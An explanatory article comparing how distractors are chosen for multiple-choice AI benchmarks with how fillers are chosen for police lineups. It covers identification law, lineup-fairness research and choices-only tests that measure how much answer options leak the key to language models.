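# Choosing distractors for multiple-choice AI benchmarks, compared with choosing fillers for police lineups

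## Police lineups and multiple-choice questions

A police lineup (in British usage, an identification parade) is a procedure in which an eyewitness looks at several people and tries to pick out the one who committed a crime. One is the suspect, and the rest are fillers, people the police know to be innocent of that crime and include for comparison. A multiple-choice benchmark is a set of questions used to measure what an AI model knows, each with a few possible answers, one of which counts as correct. In both cases somebody has to choose the wrong alternatives, and a bad choice spoils the test by making the suspect or the correct answer stand out. If the suspect is the only tall man in the lineup, a witness who remembers only that the robber was tall will pick him. Similarly, if the correct answer to a question about kidneys is the only medical term among the four options, a model can find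 it without knowing any medicine.

Psychologists compared lineups to multiple-choice questions long before large language models existed. To explain why witnesses pick a suspect who stands out, Colloff, Wade and Strange compare the witness to a student who chooses the option that looks most like the right answer, a comparison they credit to Wells's 1984 work. Some testing vocabulary also appears in lineup research. In a white paper quoted in the University of Texas at El Paso's guide *Evaluating Lineups You Or Others Have Created*, lineup researchers write "distractors" where the police would write "fillers".

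### How a lineup works

The culprit is whoever committed the crime, and the suspect is whoever the police think committed it. Researchers call a lineup target-present if the suspect is the culprit and target-absent if the suspect is innocent. In a laboratory study, the researchers stage the crime, so they know which kind of lineup they have built. The police do not know whether their suspect is the culprit, and they hold a lineup to find out.

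According to UTEP's *Lineup Fairness as Procedural Safeguard*, a properly built lineup protects an innocent suspect from a witness who has little visual memory of the culprit but still feels obliged to name someone. If such a witness picks at random, the chance of picking the suspect is one in nine with eight plausible fillers and one in six with five. Otherwise the witness picks a filler, and the police know at once that the choice was wrong. Without plausible fillers, the witness picks the suspect nearly every time, and the police record doesn't distinguish that guess from real recognition.

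### How a benchmark item works

A multiple-choice item has a stem, which is the question, and a list of options. The correct option is the key, and the wrong options are distractors. For example, the stem might be "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?" and the options Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and Mars. Jupiter is the key. Saturn is a good distractor because its day is only about half an hour longer, so a test-taker has to know something to rule it out. If the distractors were Paris, copper and Tuesday instead, the item would no longer measure knowledge of astronomy, even with the same stem and key.

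A model that guesses blindly among *k* options is right with probability 1/*k*, so the chance score on four-option items is 25%. On a benchmark of 1,000 such items, a blind guesser expects 250 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 14, and will score between roughly 223 and 277 in 95% of runs. These figures assume that every option is plausible. If two of the three distractors in each item are absurd, a test-taker who rules them out and guesses between the other two options can expect to score 50%, twice the chance score, without knowing the material. Absurd distractors are the crudest form of leak, which is any property of the options that lets a test-taker find the key more often than chance without the knowledge that the item is supposed to test.

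### The legal rule in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales follow the Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) – Code D* (2023), which took effect on 20 December 2023. It was still the current edition at the start of November 2026, according to the government's list of codes in force, *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) codes of practice*. Northern Ireland has its own code, the Department of Justice's *Code of Practice for the identification of persons by police officers* (2026), which governs procedures carried out after midnight on 30 June 2026.

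Video is the default method, and Annex A of the English code covers it. The set of images must show the suspect and at least eight other people who, "so far as possible", resemble the suspect in "age, general appearance and position in life". If two suspects of roughly similar appearance share a set, it must include at least twelve others. Annex B, on live parades, uses the same wording with "height" added.

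When a suspect has a scar, tattoo or unusual hairstyle that no available filler shares, officers may hide that part of everyone's image or add the feature to the fillers' images. They must record which they did and why. The suspect or the suspect's solicitor gets a chance to see the whole set before any witness does, and may object to it. If the objection is reasonable, the police must remove the grounds for it if practicable.

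The Home Office also set an upper limit on similarity, but in weaker terms. Under paragraph 7 of Annex A, the word "resemble" does not oblige officers to find images that are identical or extremely similar. Note A1 adds that a set of near-identical faces would not fairly test whether the witness can distinguish the suspect from others, which is the purpose of the procedure. But under paragraph 2.2, the notes for guidance are not provisions of the code, so officers have a duty to make the fillers similar enough and only guidance against making them too similar.

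Officers must also write down the witness's first description of the culprit before any procedure takes place, and the suspect's side receives it. Yet the fillers must resemble the *suspect*, whatever the witness described. Such fillers are called suspect-matched. Some American rules prefer description-matched fillers, who are chosen to fit the witness's description. The California Penal Code's *Section 859.7* (2023) requires that fillers "generally fit the eyewitness' description of the perpetrator". *Eyewitness Identification*, a memorandum Yates (2017) issued as Deputy Attorney General, recommends that federal agencies use at least five fillers who generally fit the description. Under the memorandum, the suspect's photograph should not stand out, but the fillers should not be so similar that someone who knew the suspect would struggle to tell them apart. This upper limit on similarity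 is more usable than the one in Note A1, because an officer could test it with an acquaintance of the suspect.

Matching fillers to the witness's description can produce a different lineup from matching them to the suspect. A witness who says "a heavy man of about forty with a beard" hasn't described the nose, eyes or hairline. Fillers matched to that description may differ from the suspect in all three features, while fillers matched to the suspect have to resemble him in those as well. Psychologists have tested which kind of filler works better. Question writers face the same choice, since they can pick distractors that fit what the stem asks for or distractors that resemble the key.

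### American cases on height and clothing

American courts usually face the problem when a defendant asks them to throw out an identification. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Foster v. California* (1969), the only witness to an armed robbery, apart from the robbers, was the night manager of a Western Union office. The police showed him Foster, who was close to six feet tall, alongside two men who were five feet five or six. Foster also wore a leather jacket, which the manager said was like the robber's. The manager was unsure, and he remained unsure after the police sat him across a table from Foster alone. A week or ten days later they showed him five men, and only Foster had been in the first lineup. This time the manager was "convinced" that Foster was one of the robbers.

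The Court found that these procedures violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, because they made it "all but inevitable" that the manager would identify Foster, whether or not he was the robber. It judged the procedures as a whole, so it did not decide how large a height difference is too large, or whether the jacket alone would have violated due process.

California's Supreme Court had reversed a conviction on similar grounds a year earlier, in *People v. Caruso*. Two robbery victims had described a big driver with dark wavy hair and a dark complexion. According to *Lineups and Showups*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter on California practice, none of the four other men in the lineup was Caruso's size, had his complexion or had dark wavy hair. The court called him "singularly marked for identification". In other rulings the chapter describes, the outcome depended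 on whether the defendant's distinctive feature matched what witnesses had reported. A defendant who was the only person in a gold shirt and sweater lost his challenge because the witness hadn't described any such clothing. Another lost his challenge over a head tattoo because no witness had noticed one on the gunman. But a court did find a lineup suggestive when only the defendant wore a blue denim jacket like the one the victim had reported. California judges ask whether the suspect stands out in a way that would prompt the witness to choose him, and a difference with no link to the crime seldom meets that test.

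The remedy of copying a feature onto everybody is an old one. When the FBI arranged the lineup in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Wade* (1967), every man in the row wore strips of tape on his face, as the bank robber allegedly had. (The Court's objection was to the absence of Wade's lawyer. The tape was not the trouble.)

People often describe the rule as requiring fillers of the same height, build and complexion. That is a fair summary of what many judges look at, but no single legal text requires it for everyone. Annex A of the English code mentions neither build nor complexion. Yates listed gender, race, skin color, facial hair and age among the characteristics that matter. In the California rulings, one judge notes race, height and weight, and another notes age and build. American judges also tolerate considerable differences between the suspect and the fillers. In a New York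 appeal reproduced by FindLaw, a defendant complained that he was the only one in the lineup with protruding or large eyes, and the court answered that nobody is entitled to a lineup of people identical to himself.

Courts can admit an identification even when the lineup was bad. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), due process concerns arise only when the police used a procedure that was both suggestive and unnecessary, and even then the identification is not automatically excluded. Judges ask whether it was reliable anyway, for instance because the witness had a long look at the culprit in good light. The due process cases therefore set only the minimum a court will accept, and Code D and the Yates memorandum are better guides to building a fair lineup.

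### What corresponds to what

| Police lineup | Multiple-choice item |
|---|---|
| The witness's description of the culprit | The stem |
| The suspect | The key |
| A filler | A distractor |
| The witness | The model |
| The witness's memory of the culprit's face | The model's knowledge of the subject |

A lineup is meant to test a witness's memory, and a multiple-choice item is meant to test knowledge of a subject. So a lineup is fair if a person who has only the description cannot pick out the suspect, and an item is sound if someone who can read the stem but knows nothing of the subject cannot pick out the key. Benchmark researchers often hide the stem as well, in what they call a choices-only test.

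The analogy is weakest at the second row. A suspect may be innocent, whereas the key is meant to be correct (keys are sometimes wrong, but then the item is broken). An unfair lineup can therefore lead a witness to identify an innocent person, and researchers can count these errors by running target-absent lineups. A leaking item produces extra right answers, which raise the score just as knowledge would, so researchers can't separate the two from the score alone.

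The same difference means that distractors have a stricter limit on similarity than fillers do. If a filler were the suspect's identical twin, the lineup would be useless, but the filler would still be innocent and the police would still know which twin they suspected. A distractor that means the same as the key is a second correct answer, so question writers who keep making distractors more similar to the key will eventually produce a faulty item instead of a harder one.

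Witnesses can also decline to choose. Under Code D, the officer must tell the witness that the person they saw "may, or may not, appear" in the images, and that they should say so if they cannot make an identification. California requires a warning that the witness should not feel compelled to identify anyone, and the script that Yates recommended includes the words "You may not recognize anyone. That is okay." Models usually cannot decline. Some benchmarks offer "none of the above" or give credit for abstaining, but the ordinary format forces a choice and gives full marks for a lucky guess. Fillers are supposed to guard against the witness who has no real memory and picks somebody anyway, which is an occasional problem for the police but is what the standard benchmark instructions require of a model that does not know the answer.

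A witness normally sees one lineup, or a few, while a model may see thousands of items. The court was right not to worry about the defendant's gold shirt, because a witness looking at a single lineup could not have used it to work out who the suspect was. But if the suspect wore gold in most of a thousand lineups, someone who had studied a few hundred of them with their outcomes could do well on the rest by picking gold shirts, without having witnessed anything. A model can be in the same position because developers may train it on one part of a benchmark and test it on another. Even if they don't, its training text may include many exam questions with their answers, written by people who share the same habits. If writers tend to make the correct option a little longer than the others, a model can learn to use length to pick the answer.

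Police rules address this on a small scale. Yates advised against reusing fillers in arrays for different suspects when the same witness will see them, because a witness who recognised a filler from an earlier array could rule that person out. Foster's case went wrong partly because he was the only man to appear twice. But lineup rules mostly concern one lineup at a time, and a benchmark can pass that kind of inspection item by item and still leak clues to its answers. A question-writing habit that raises the accuracy of blind guessing from 25% to 30% is invisible in any one question. Over 1,000 questions, it adds about 50 right answers, which is between three and four standard deviations above chance. That is enough to raise a model's score and for an auditor to detect.

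## How lineup researchers measure and explain a suspect who stands out

### The mock-witness test

To find out whether a suspect stands out, researchers show the lineup to people who never saw the crime. These mock witnesses read the real witness's description of the culprit, look at the photographs and say whom they think the police suspect. They can rely only on the description and on anything in the photographs that gives the suspect away. In a fair lineup of six, each lineup member should get about a sixth of the choices.

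Functional size is the number of mock witnesses divided by the number who pick the suspect. If 10 out of 60 pick the suspect from six photographs, the functional size is 6, as it should be for a fair lineup of six. If 30 pick him, it is 2, because somebody guessing from the description picks him half the time, as in a fair lineup of two. Functional size can also be larger than the number of photographs. In *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, Steblay and Wells (2020) give the example of a lineup where only one of 50 mock witnesses picks the suspect, so the functional size is 50. They call such lineups reverse-biased, because something steers people away from the suspect.

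A test with 60 mock witnesses measures a lineup's fairness only roughly. In a fair six-person lineup, the number who pick the suspect has a standard deviation of nearly 3, so anything from 5 to 15 picks is unremarkable, which corresponds to functional sizes from 12 down to 4. A functional size of 2 is therefore clear evidence of bias, but 5 is not.

Effective size, a related measure, estimates how many people in the lineup are plausible choices, regardless of which one is the suspect. In a common version, devised by Tredoux, researchers square each person's share of the choices, add up the squares and divide one by the total. If half the mock witnesses pick the suspect and the rest divide evenly among five fillers, the effective size is 1/(0.5² + 5 × 0.1²), or 3.3, while the functional size is 2. Effective size doesn't measure the suspect's risk, because if all the choices are split evenly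 between two fillers, it is 2 even though nobody has picked the suspect.

Steblay and Wells gathered mock-witness results for 365 lineups that police in eight American cities had shown to real witnesses. In 149 of them, or 41%, mock witnesses picked the suspect significantly more often than chance. About another 20% were reverse-biased, meaning that mock witnesses picked the suspect less often than chance. The police forces knew that researchers were collecting the lineups, and many officers had been trained to build them.

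Averages hid much of this. Across 190 of these lineups, mock witnesses picked the suspect 21% of the time, which was not significantly above the one in six expected by chance. But only 43% of the lineups were fair. A third were biased towards the suspect and a quarter away from him, and these biases partly cancelled out in the average. Averaging a choices-only test over a whole benchmark can hide bias in the same way, if some items point to the key and others point away from it.

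It is less clear how much the bias affected the real witnesses. In a sample of 116 lineups, the mean functional size was 7.4 when the witness had picked the suspect and 14.2 when the witness had picked a filler. But a simpler measure, the share of mock witnesses choosing the suspect, did not differ significantly between the two groups (24% against 16%). Nobody knows for certain which suspects in police records were guilty, so researchers have to stage crimes to test whether a way of choosing fillers makes witnesses more accurate.

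### A model of the witness's memory

In staged-crime studies, researchers measure the correct identification rate, which is the share of target-present lineups in which the witness picks the culprit. They also measure the false identification rate, which is the share of target-absent lineups in which the witness picks the innocent suspect. Good fillers raise the correct identification rate without raising the false identification rate. If fillers merely make witnesses more willing to pick the suspect, both rates go up.

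In *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021) predict these rates from a simple model. A face has 20 features, such as eye colour, each with five possible settings. The witness remembers all 20 settings of the culprit's face and has told the police five of them. Description-matched fillers are chosen to share those five. On each of the other 15 features, a filler matches the culprit only by chance, with probability 1/5, which adds three matches on average. A filler therefore matches the witness's memory on an average of eight features, while a guilty suspect matches it on all 20.

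Each feature produces a noisy familiarity signal with a variance of 1. The signal averages 1 if the feature matches memory and 0 if it doesn't. The witness adds up the 20 signals for each face. The total averages 20 for the culprit and 8 for a filler. Because variances add, the total's standard deviation is √20, or about 4.47, for both. The witness picks the face with the highest total if it passes a threshold, and otherwise rejects the lineup.

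The model comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that measures the distance between two such distributions as d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Here d′ = (20 − 8)/√20 = 2.68.

Suppose the suspect is guilty and the police choose fillers who also resemble him in ways the description doesn't mention. If each filler is chosen to share five more of his features, ten features match by design and an average of two of the other ten match by chance. This raises the filler's average to 12 and lowers d′ to 8/√20 = 1.79. If the police instead choose fillers who match the description but differ from him in everything else, only the five described features match and d′ rises.

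| Fillers shown with a guilty suspect | Features matching memory | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the description, differ in everything else | 5 | 3.35 |
| Fit the description, otherwise random | 8 | 2.68 |
| Fit the description and share five more features | 12 | 1.79 |

The drop in d′ from 2.68 to 1.79 is large. A witness who always picks the highest of six independent totals would pick the culprit about 90% of the time at a d′ of 2.68 and about 70% of the time at 1.79.

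In the model, similar fillers do not make up for this by protecting innocent suspects. Colloff, Wilson and colleagues show why with a single feature. Suppose the culprit has blue eyes, which the witness remembers but did not mention. An innocent suspect has blue eyes with probability 0.2, and so does a filler who shares the suspect's eye colour. A filler whose eye colour differs from the suspect's can have blue eyes only if the suspect does not, which has probability 0.8. Blue is then one of four remaining colours, so the filler has blue eyes with probability 0.8 × 1/4, which is also 0.2.

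So changing how closely a filler resembles an innocent suspect does not, on average, change how closely the filler resembles the culprit. The innocent suspect and the fillers match the witness's memory equally well (d′ between them is zero), so the suspect's risk of being picked stays the same. The model implies that police should gather people who fit the description and then choose the ones who look *least* like the suspect.

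This advice was not new. In 1993, Wells, Rydell and Seelau compared similar and dissimilar fillers, all matched to the witness's description. *Modeling face similarity in police lineups* (Shen, Colloff and colleagues, 2022) reports that witnesses made fewer correct identifications with the similar fillers, and that false identifications did not differ significantly. But the 1993 study had no model to explain the result, and most readers took it as support for description-matched fillers in general.

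### Two experiments with opposite results

To test the model, Colloff, Wilson and colleagues used a video of a white man stealing a laptop from an office. They asked people to describe the thief from memory, then picked 328 men who fitted the common description from photographs in American prison databases. Other participants rated how much each man looked like the thief. The researchers chose a man with a middling rating as the innocent suspect, and another group rated how much the remaining 327 men looked like him. The researchers could then sort those 327 men into thirds of low, medium and high similarity to either the thief or the innocent suspect.

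The first experiment, with two replications, had 10,559 participants. They watched the video, played Tetris for five minutes and then saw six photographs, and they could answer that the thief was not present. The fillers had low, medium or high similarity to the thief in target-present lineups, and to the innocent suspect in target-absent lineups. This matches real police work, where officers can compare fillers only with the person they suspect.

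The second experiment had 9,173 participants, also over three runs, and used the same target-present lineups. In its target-absent lineups, however, the researchers chose fillers by their similarity to the absent thief.

| Similarity of fillers | Experiment 1: correct | Experiment 1: false | Experiment 2: correct | Experiment 2: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64% | 5% | 62% | 10% |
| Medium | 61% | 5% | 59% | 5% |
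| High | 52% | 5% | 49% | 3% |

In the first experiment, dissimilar fillers raised correct identifications by about 10 percentage points compared with highly similar ones, while false identifications hardly changed. Only three of those points came from reducing similarity from medium to low, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.043). False identifications were rare, fewer than 100 in each condition, so a small trend could have gone undetected.

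In the second experiment, dissimilar fillers still helped witnesses pick the thief, but they raised the false identification rate from 3% to 10%. The researchers then compared correct identification rates at equal false identification rates, using witnesses' confidence ratings to plot one rate against the other. By this measure, witnesses distinguished guilty from innocent suspects best with dissimilar fillers in the first experiment and worst with them in the second.

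The rise in false identifications follows from the model. Fillers chosen to be unlike the thief match the witness's memory on only the five described features. The innocent suspect wasn't chosen that way and still matches on eight, so he stands out, with a d′ of 3/√20, or 0.67. Fillers chosen to resemble the thief match on more features than the innocent suspect does, so witnesses choose him less often. In the supplement's example, these fillers match on 13 features and his d′ is −1.12.

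That accounts for the higher false identification rate but not for the loss of discrimination. In the basic model, dissimilar fillers make guilty and innocent suspects stand out by the same amount, so the difference between the two d′ values stays at 2.68. To explain that loss, Colloff, Wilson and colleagues add an assumption from Wixted and Mickes's diagnostic-feature-detection theory, that witnesses ignore features that everyone in the lineup visibly shares. Those features add noise and don't help tell one face from another. When fillers resemble the thief, witnesses can ignore more features, and the difference between the two d′ values is 3.98, compared with 3.10 when fillers are dissimilar.

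Oriet and Fitzgerald (2017) found a similar contrast with a different method in *The single lineup paradigm*. They showed each participant one of two similar-looking men, then a lineup that always contained the same one of the two. The same lineup was thus target-present for participants who had seen him and target-absent for those who had seen the other man. In the last of their three experiments, with 356 people, correct identifications of a guilty suspect fell from 77% with dissimilar fillers to 60% with similar ones. Fillers that resembled an innocent suspect gave him little protection, as false identifications were 26% with dissimilar fillers and 21% with similar ones, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers instead chose fillers by their resemblance to the culprit, as in a traditional experiment, similar fillers cut false identifications from 35% to 8%.

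This helps explain why similar fillers seemed to protect innocent suspects in older studies. Oriet and Fitzgerald cite a review of 25 lineup experiments, nearly all of which used the same fillers whether or not the culprit was present. Police can't build lineups that way when their suspect is innocent, because they don't know what the culprit looks like. Question writers do know the correct answer, so only lineups that include the culprit are directly comparable to their questions. In those lineups, both teams found that close resemblance made the culprit harder to identify.

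Colloff, Wilson and colleagues expect dissimilar fillers to increase false identifications of innocent suspects who look like the culprit and reduce those of innocent suspects who do not, leaving the overall risk about the same. They compare this to good lighting, which nobody would give up even though it also makes a lookalike easier to pick. They did not test the prediction, because their innocent suspect looked only moderately like the culprit, and they said their results had no immediate implications for policy.

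Shen and colleagues later refined the model. When faces share features, their familiarity signals tend to rise and fall together, so it matters whether a witness judges each face alone or compares it with the others. Shen and colleagues concluded that witnesses go by how far the strongest signal stands out from the rest of the lineup. Under that rule, a filler affects the outcome even if nobody would pick him, because the witness still compares the suspect with him.

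### Suspects with a distinctive feature

In 1986 a woman picked Leonard Callace out of a lineup as the man who had attacked her. She had described an attacker with a full beard and reddish-blonde, afro-style hair. Callace had straight hair, but he had a full beard, while the five other men had only moustaches. He spent six years in prison before DNA evidence showed he was not the attacker.

Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), in *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, tested this kind of lineup on 8,925 people. Each participant watched one of four short videos of a crime and then saw six photographs. The culprit in each video had a distinctive mark or other feature on his face. In some lineups, only the suspect had the feature. In the others, the researchers copied the feature onto the fillers, pixelated that part of every face, or covered it with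 a black rectangle. Police in England and Wales use these remedies for distinctive suspects.

When only the suspect had the feature, 57% of participants correctly identified the culprit, compared with 28% to 31% in the three fair versions. But when the culprit was absent, 36% picked an innocent man who had a similar feature, compared with about 9% in the fair versions. The researchers estimated the 9% by dividing all the wrong picks by six, because the fair lineups without the culprit had no designated suspect. At these rates, if half of all suspects are guilty, an identification of the suspect is right about 61% of the time in the unfair lineup and about 76% of the time in the fair ones.

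Participants who saw the unfair lineups were less accurate at every level of confidence, and they didn't become less confident to compensate. Colloff attributes this to participants "just picking the only plausible option" instead of using their memory of the face (Association for Psychological Science, *Witnesses Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects with 'Unfair' Lineups*). The distinctive feature couldn't help them tell the culprit from the innocent suspect, because both had it.

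If the researchers had run only target-present lineups, the unfair version would have looked like the best of the four, with nearly twice as many correct answers as the others. Benchmark designers normally run only the equivalent of target-present lineups, because nearly every item includes the correct answer.

The three fair versions did about equally well, but an earlier study had favoured copying the feature over hiding it. In that study, *Creating Fair Lineups for Suspects With Distinctive Features*, Zarkadi, Wade and Stewart (2009) showed students 32 faces for two seconds each. Six of these were target faces with a distinctive feature, such as a scar, a tattoo or a moustache, and the students then tried to find them in lineups. In some lineups every face had the feature, and in others the researchers had removed it from the target. In the first experiment, every lineup contained a target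 and the 110 participants had to choose someone, and they did better when every face had the feature.

The second experiment, with 85 students, added lineups without the target and let students choose nobody. Students picked the right face about 50% of the time when everyone had the feature and about 30% of the time when nobody did, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. When the target was absent, they wrongly picked someone about 60% of the time under both methods.

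Zarkadi and colleagues explain the advantage with a model in which a shared distinctive feature multiplies the similarity between two faces. Suppose, for illustration, that the target's similarity to the remembered face is 0.6 and a filler's is 0.3, and that the other faces in memory together add 1 to the familiarity of each. The totals are 1.6 and 1.3, so the target is 1.23 times as familiar as the filler. If both also have the remembered scar, and the scar doubles their similarity to the remembered face, the totals become 2.2 and 1.6, and the ratio rises to 1.38.

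The advantage in this example depends on the other faces in memory. If there were none, the ratio would be 2 with or without the scar. That may be why Colloff, Wade and Strange, whose participants had only one culprit to remember, found no difference between copying and hiding. Their study was also much larger, and its task was closer to what a real witness does. There is strong evidence that police should do one or the other, but only weak evidence about which is better.

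### How many fillers a lineup needs

If fillers help by showing the witness which features everyone shares, a few should be enough. Another experiment tested this on 10,433 people, who saw either the suspect alone or a lineup of three, six, nine or twelve people. Witnesses distinguished guilty from innocent suspects better with a lineup than with a single photograph, but they did no better with six, nine or twelve people than with three. Larger lineups only made them less likely to pick the suspect, whether he was guilty or innocent.

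That drop still protects an innocent suspect from a witness who is guessing, but it also means fewer correct identifications. The researchers advised police to worry more about the quality of fillers than their number.

### When the description says too little

Not every study has found that dissimilar fillers help. A 2023 experiment calculated the similarity of faces instead of relying on human ratings. The researchers downloaded 82,028 Florida mugshots, used software to locate 68 points on each usable face, and combined the coordinates with age and predicted race to calculate how different any two faces were. Each of 406 participants then saw 24 lineups at four levels of similarity. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that the least similar fillers would work best. Similarity made no significant difference to how well participants distinguished guilty from innocent suspects,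 though they did slightly better with the most similar fillers.

The result doesn't refute the model, because the least similar lineups were probably unfair. The researchers matched the fillers to the suspect on sex, race and age group, but not to anyone's description. In the least similar target-absent lineups, 30% of the participants' picks were the innocent suspect, compared with the 17% expected from a fair lineup. Participants were also tested with the same photograph they had studied, which made recognition easier than it is for a witness to a crime. Still, the experiment shows how much the advice to choose dissimilar fillers depends on having a description that captures what the witness remembers.

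Real descriptions often leave out basic details. Lindsay, Martin and Webber (1994), in *Default Values in Eyewitness Descriptions*, examined 100 descriptions from staged thefts and 105 descriptions of real criminals from a newspaper in Kingston, Ontario. The staged-theft descriptions contained 7.4 pieces of information on average, and the newspaper descriptions contained 3.9. Only 43% of the staged-theft witnesses mentioned the thief's race, though 98% got it right when the researchers asked. They had noticed it but left it out because everybody would assume it. Lindsay and colleagues call such unspoken assumptions default values. A clean-shaven face is another, since witnesses seldom mention that a man had no beard.

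Fillers can therefore match everything the witness said while the suspect still best matches what the witness meant. To test this, the researchers staged a theft and showed witnesses one of three six-photo lineups in which an innocent man took the thief's place. When the fillers closely resembled the thief, 8% of witnesses picked the innocent man. That rose to 25% with ordinary fillers chosen to match the description, and to 50% with fillers who matched the description but otherwise looked as unlike the thief as possible. No one shown that last lineup picked a filler.

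The 50% figure probably overstates the danger in police work. It comes from only 34 witnesses, and the innocent man was among the quarter of available faces most similar to the thief. The researchers also chose fillers who looked unlike the thief. Colloff, Wilson and colleagues later did the same in their second experiment, and false identifications rose there too. Police who look for fillers unlike an innocent *suspect* would not produce this bias as reliably. But Lindsay and colleagues also point out that an officer who wants a biased lineup could build one this way and defend it as description-matched.

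A mock-witness test may miss a suspect who stands out. Lindsay and colleagues imagine a witness from a Greek neighbourhood who describes a heavy-set man in his twenties with dark hair, but doesn't mention that he looked Greek because the witness takes it for granted. If all the men in the lineup fit that description but only the suspect looks Greek, mock witnesses from elsewhere will spread their choices evenly and the lineup will pass the test, even though the suspect may be the only plausible choice to the real witness.

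Steblay and Wells found signs of the same weakness in real police lineups. Mock witnesses who read a detailed description picked the suspect more often than those who read a brief one, so a lineup can look fair only because the description was short. They favour a blended approach, in which police start from the witness's description and also consider the suspect's appearance. If the description is sparse, police would choose fillers who match the suspect on basic characteristics such as sex, race, age and facial hair, even if the witness never mentioned them.

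## How much of the answer the options reveal when the question is hidden

The exact counterpart of a mock witness would be a test-taker who has the stem and the options but knows nothing about the subject. People like this are easy to recruit, but a large language model has read about nearly every subject that a benchmark covers, and researchers can't make it forget one temporarily. They therefore hide the stem. In a choices-only test, they show the model only the options, ask it to pick the key and compare its score with chance.

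A choices-only test is like showing a lineup to people who haven't even read the description, and it misses any clue that depends on the stem. In an example from WGU Labs, which is developing an AI system that writes assessment questions, the stem ends with "is an example of an", and only one of the three options, "Education record", begins with a vowel. Anyone who reads the stem can find the key from the grammar, but a choices-only test would miss this flaw. A model may also choose correctly because it knows which of four statements is true, which is not obviously the question writer's fault.

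WGU Labs tested its questions on people with and without the stem. Twelve technology students answered three-option items on nursing or elementary education, with the stem removed from half the items. They got 67% of 240 answers right, against 33% expected by chance, which gives a functional size of about 1.5. Scores on the complete items, which are the true equivalent of a mock-witness test, were about the same as scores on the bare options, so the options themselves probably gave the answers away. However, twelve students are too few to rule out a modest difference between the two forms, and some already knew something about the subject, rating their knowledge of elementary education as high as 8 out of 10.

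### Running the test

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the test on questions from Ukraine's exam for prospective appeal-court judges, whose bank has 11,990 four-option items. In the prompt, Ovcharov stated that the question was hidden and asked for only the letter of the option most likely to be correct.

The chance score depends on how often a model picks each letter. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose the correct answer on 29.2% of a set of 8,128 of these items, but it answered A on 92% of them, and A was correct on 29%. To calculate the score expected from such a habit alone, Ovcharov multiplies the share of the model's answers at each letter by the share of correct answers at that letter, then adds the four products. For Llama the sum is 28.7%, so the content of the options could account for only the remaining half a percentage point.

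Researchers can also cancel out a model's preference for certain positions by testing it with the key in each of the four positions in turn. If the model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the key at A is how often it picks A, and likewise for B, C and D. These four rates add up to 100%, so they average exactly 25%, however strong the preference. Ovcharov did this with 400 items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the key 12% of the time when it was at A and 65% of the time when it was at D, which shows a very strong preference for the last option. But its accuracy averaged 36% across the four positions, so it was also getting information from the content of the options.

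The wording of the prompt matters less. Across five phrasings, GPT-5.6 scored between 46% and 52% on those 400 items, and Amazon's Nova Pro scored between 22% and 27%.

To check that the test didn't find leaks everywhere, Ovcharov also ran it on LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams. In its four-option items, every option refers to a numbered list in the stem, as in "i and iii". Hiding the stem therefore leaves almost nothing to read, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance.

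### From hypothesis-only baselines to prompted models

The method comes from research on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In 2018 Gururangan, Poliak and their colleagues showed that classifiers could often get the answer from the hypothesis alone. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a simple classifier using only six surface features of the text still beats chance on SNLI and MultiNLI, the task's two best-known datasets.

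In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave only the answer options to prompted language models instead of trained classifiers. They tested four models that anyone could download at the time: LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). Each prompt contained 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat the majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often correct. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it chose the correct option 58.5% of the time.

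A model might pick the right answer without seeing the question because the benchmark was in its training data and it memorized the answers. To test this, Balepur and colleagues gave models the question with four copies of the right answer, or with four blanks, and asked for the correct letter. Only a model that had memorized the item could do well, and models beat the baseline only once, by very little. This test would not detect memorization if a model had trained on the items with the options in a different order.

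The researchers also tested whether the models judged each option separately or compared them. They showed the options one at a time, asked whether each was true, and converted the answers to a comparable score (a model that accepts three options, including the key, gets a third of a point). On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse than when they saw all the options together, so part of the information lies in how the options differ. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.

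Some of the success came from guessing the missing question. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 to write the question first and then answer it. For 43 of its correct answers on ARC, it wrote a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. Newer models can do this with harder material. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models of the twelve tested reconstruct about 25% of hidden medical questions from the four options.

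### A classifier trained on the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. If a benchmark came with a training set, they used that. Otherwise they split the test items at random, trained the model on one half and scored it on the other, so it could not succeed just by memorising the training items.

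| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Functional size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 2.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 2.0 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 1.1 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 1.1 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with extra distractors written by a language model, and SuperGPQA covers graduate-level subjects. The questions in MMMU-Pro are about images, which the classifier was not given either. The HellaSwag figure seems to come from a separate run with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

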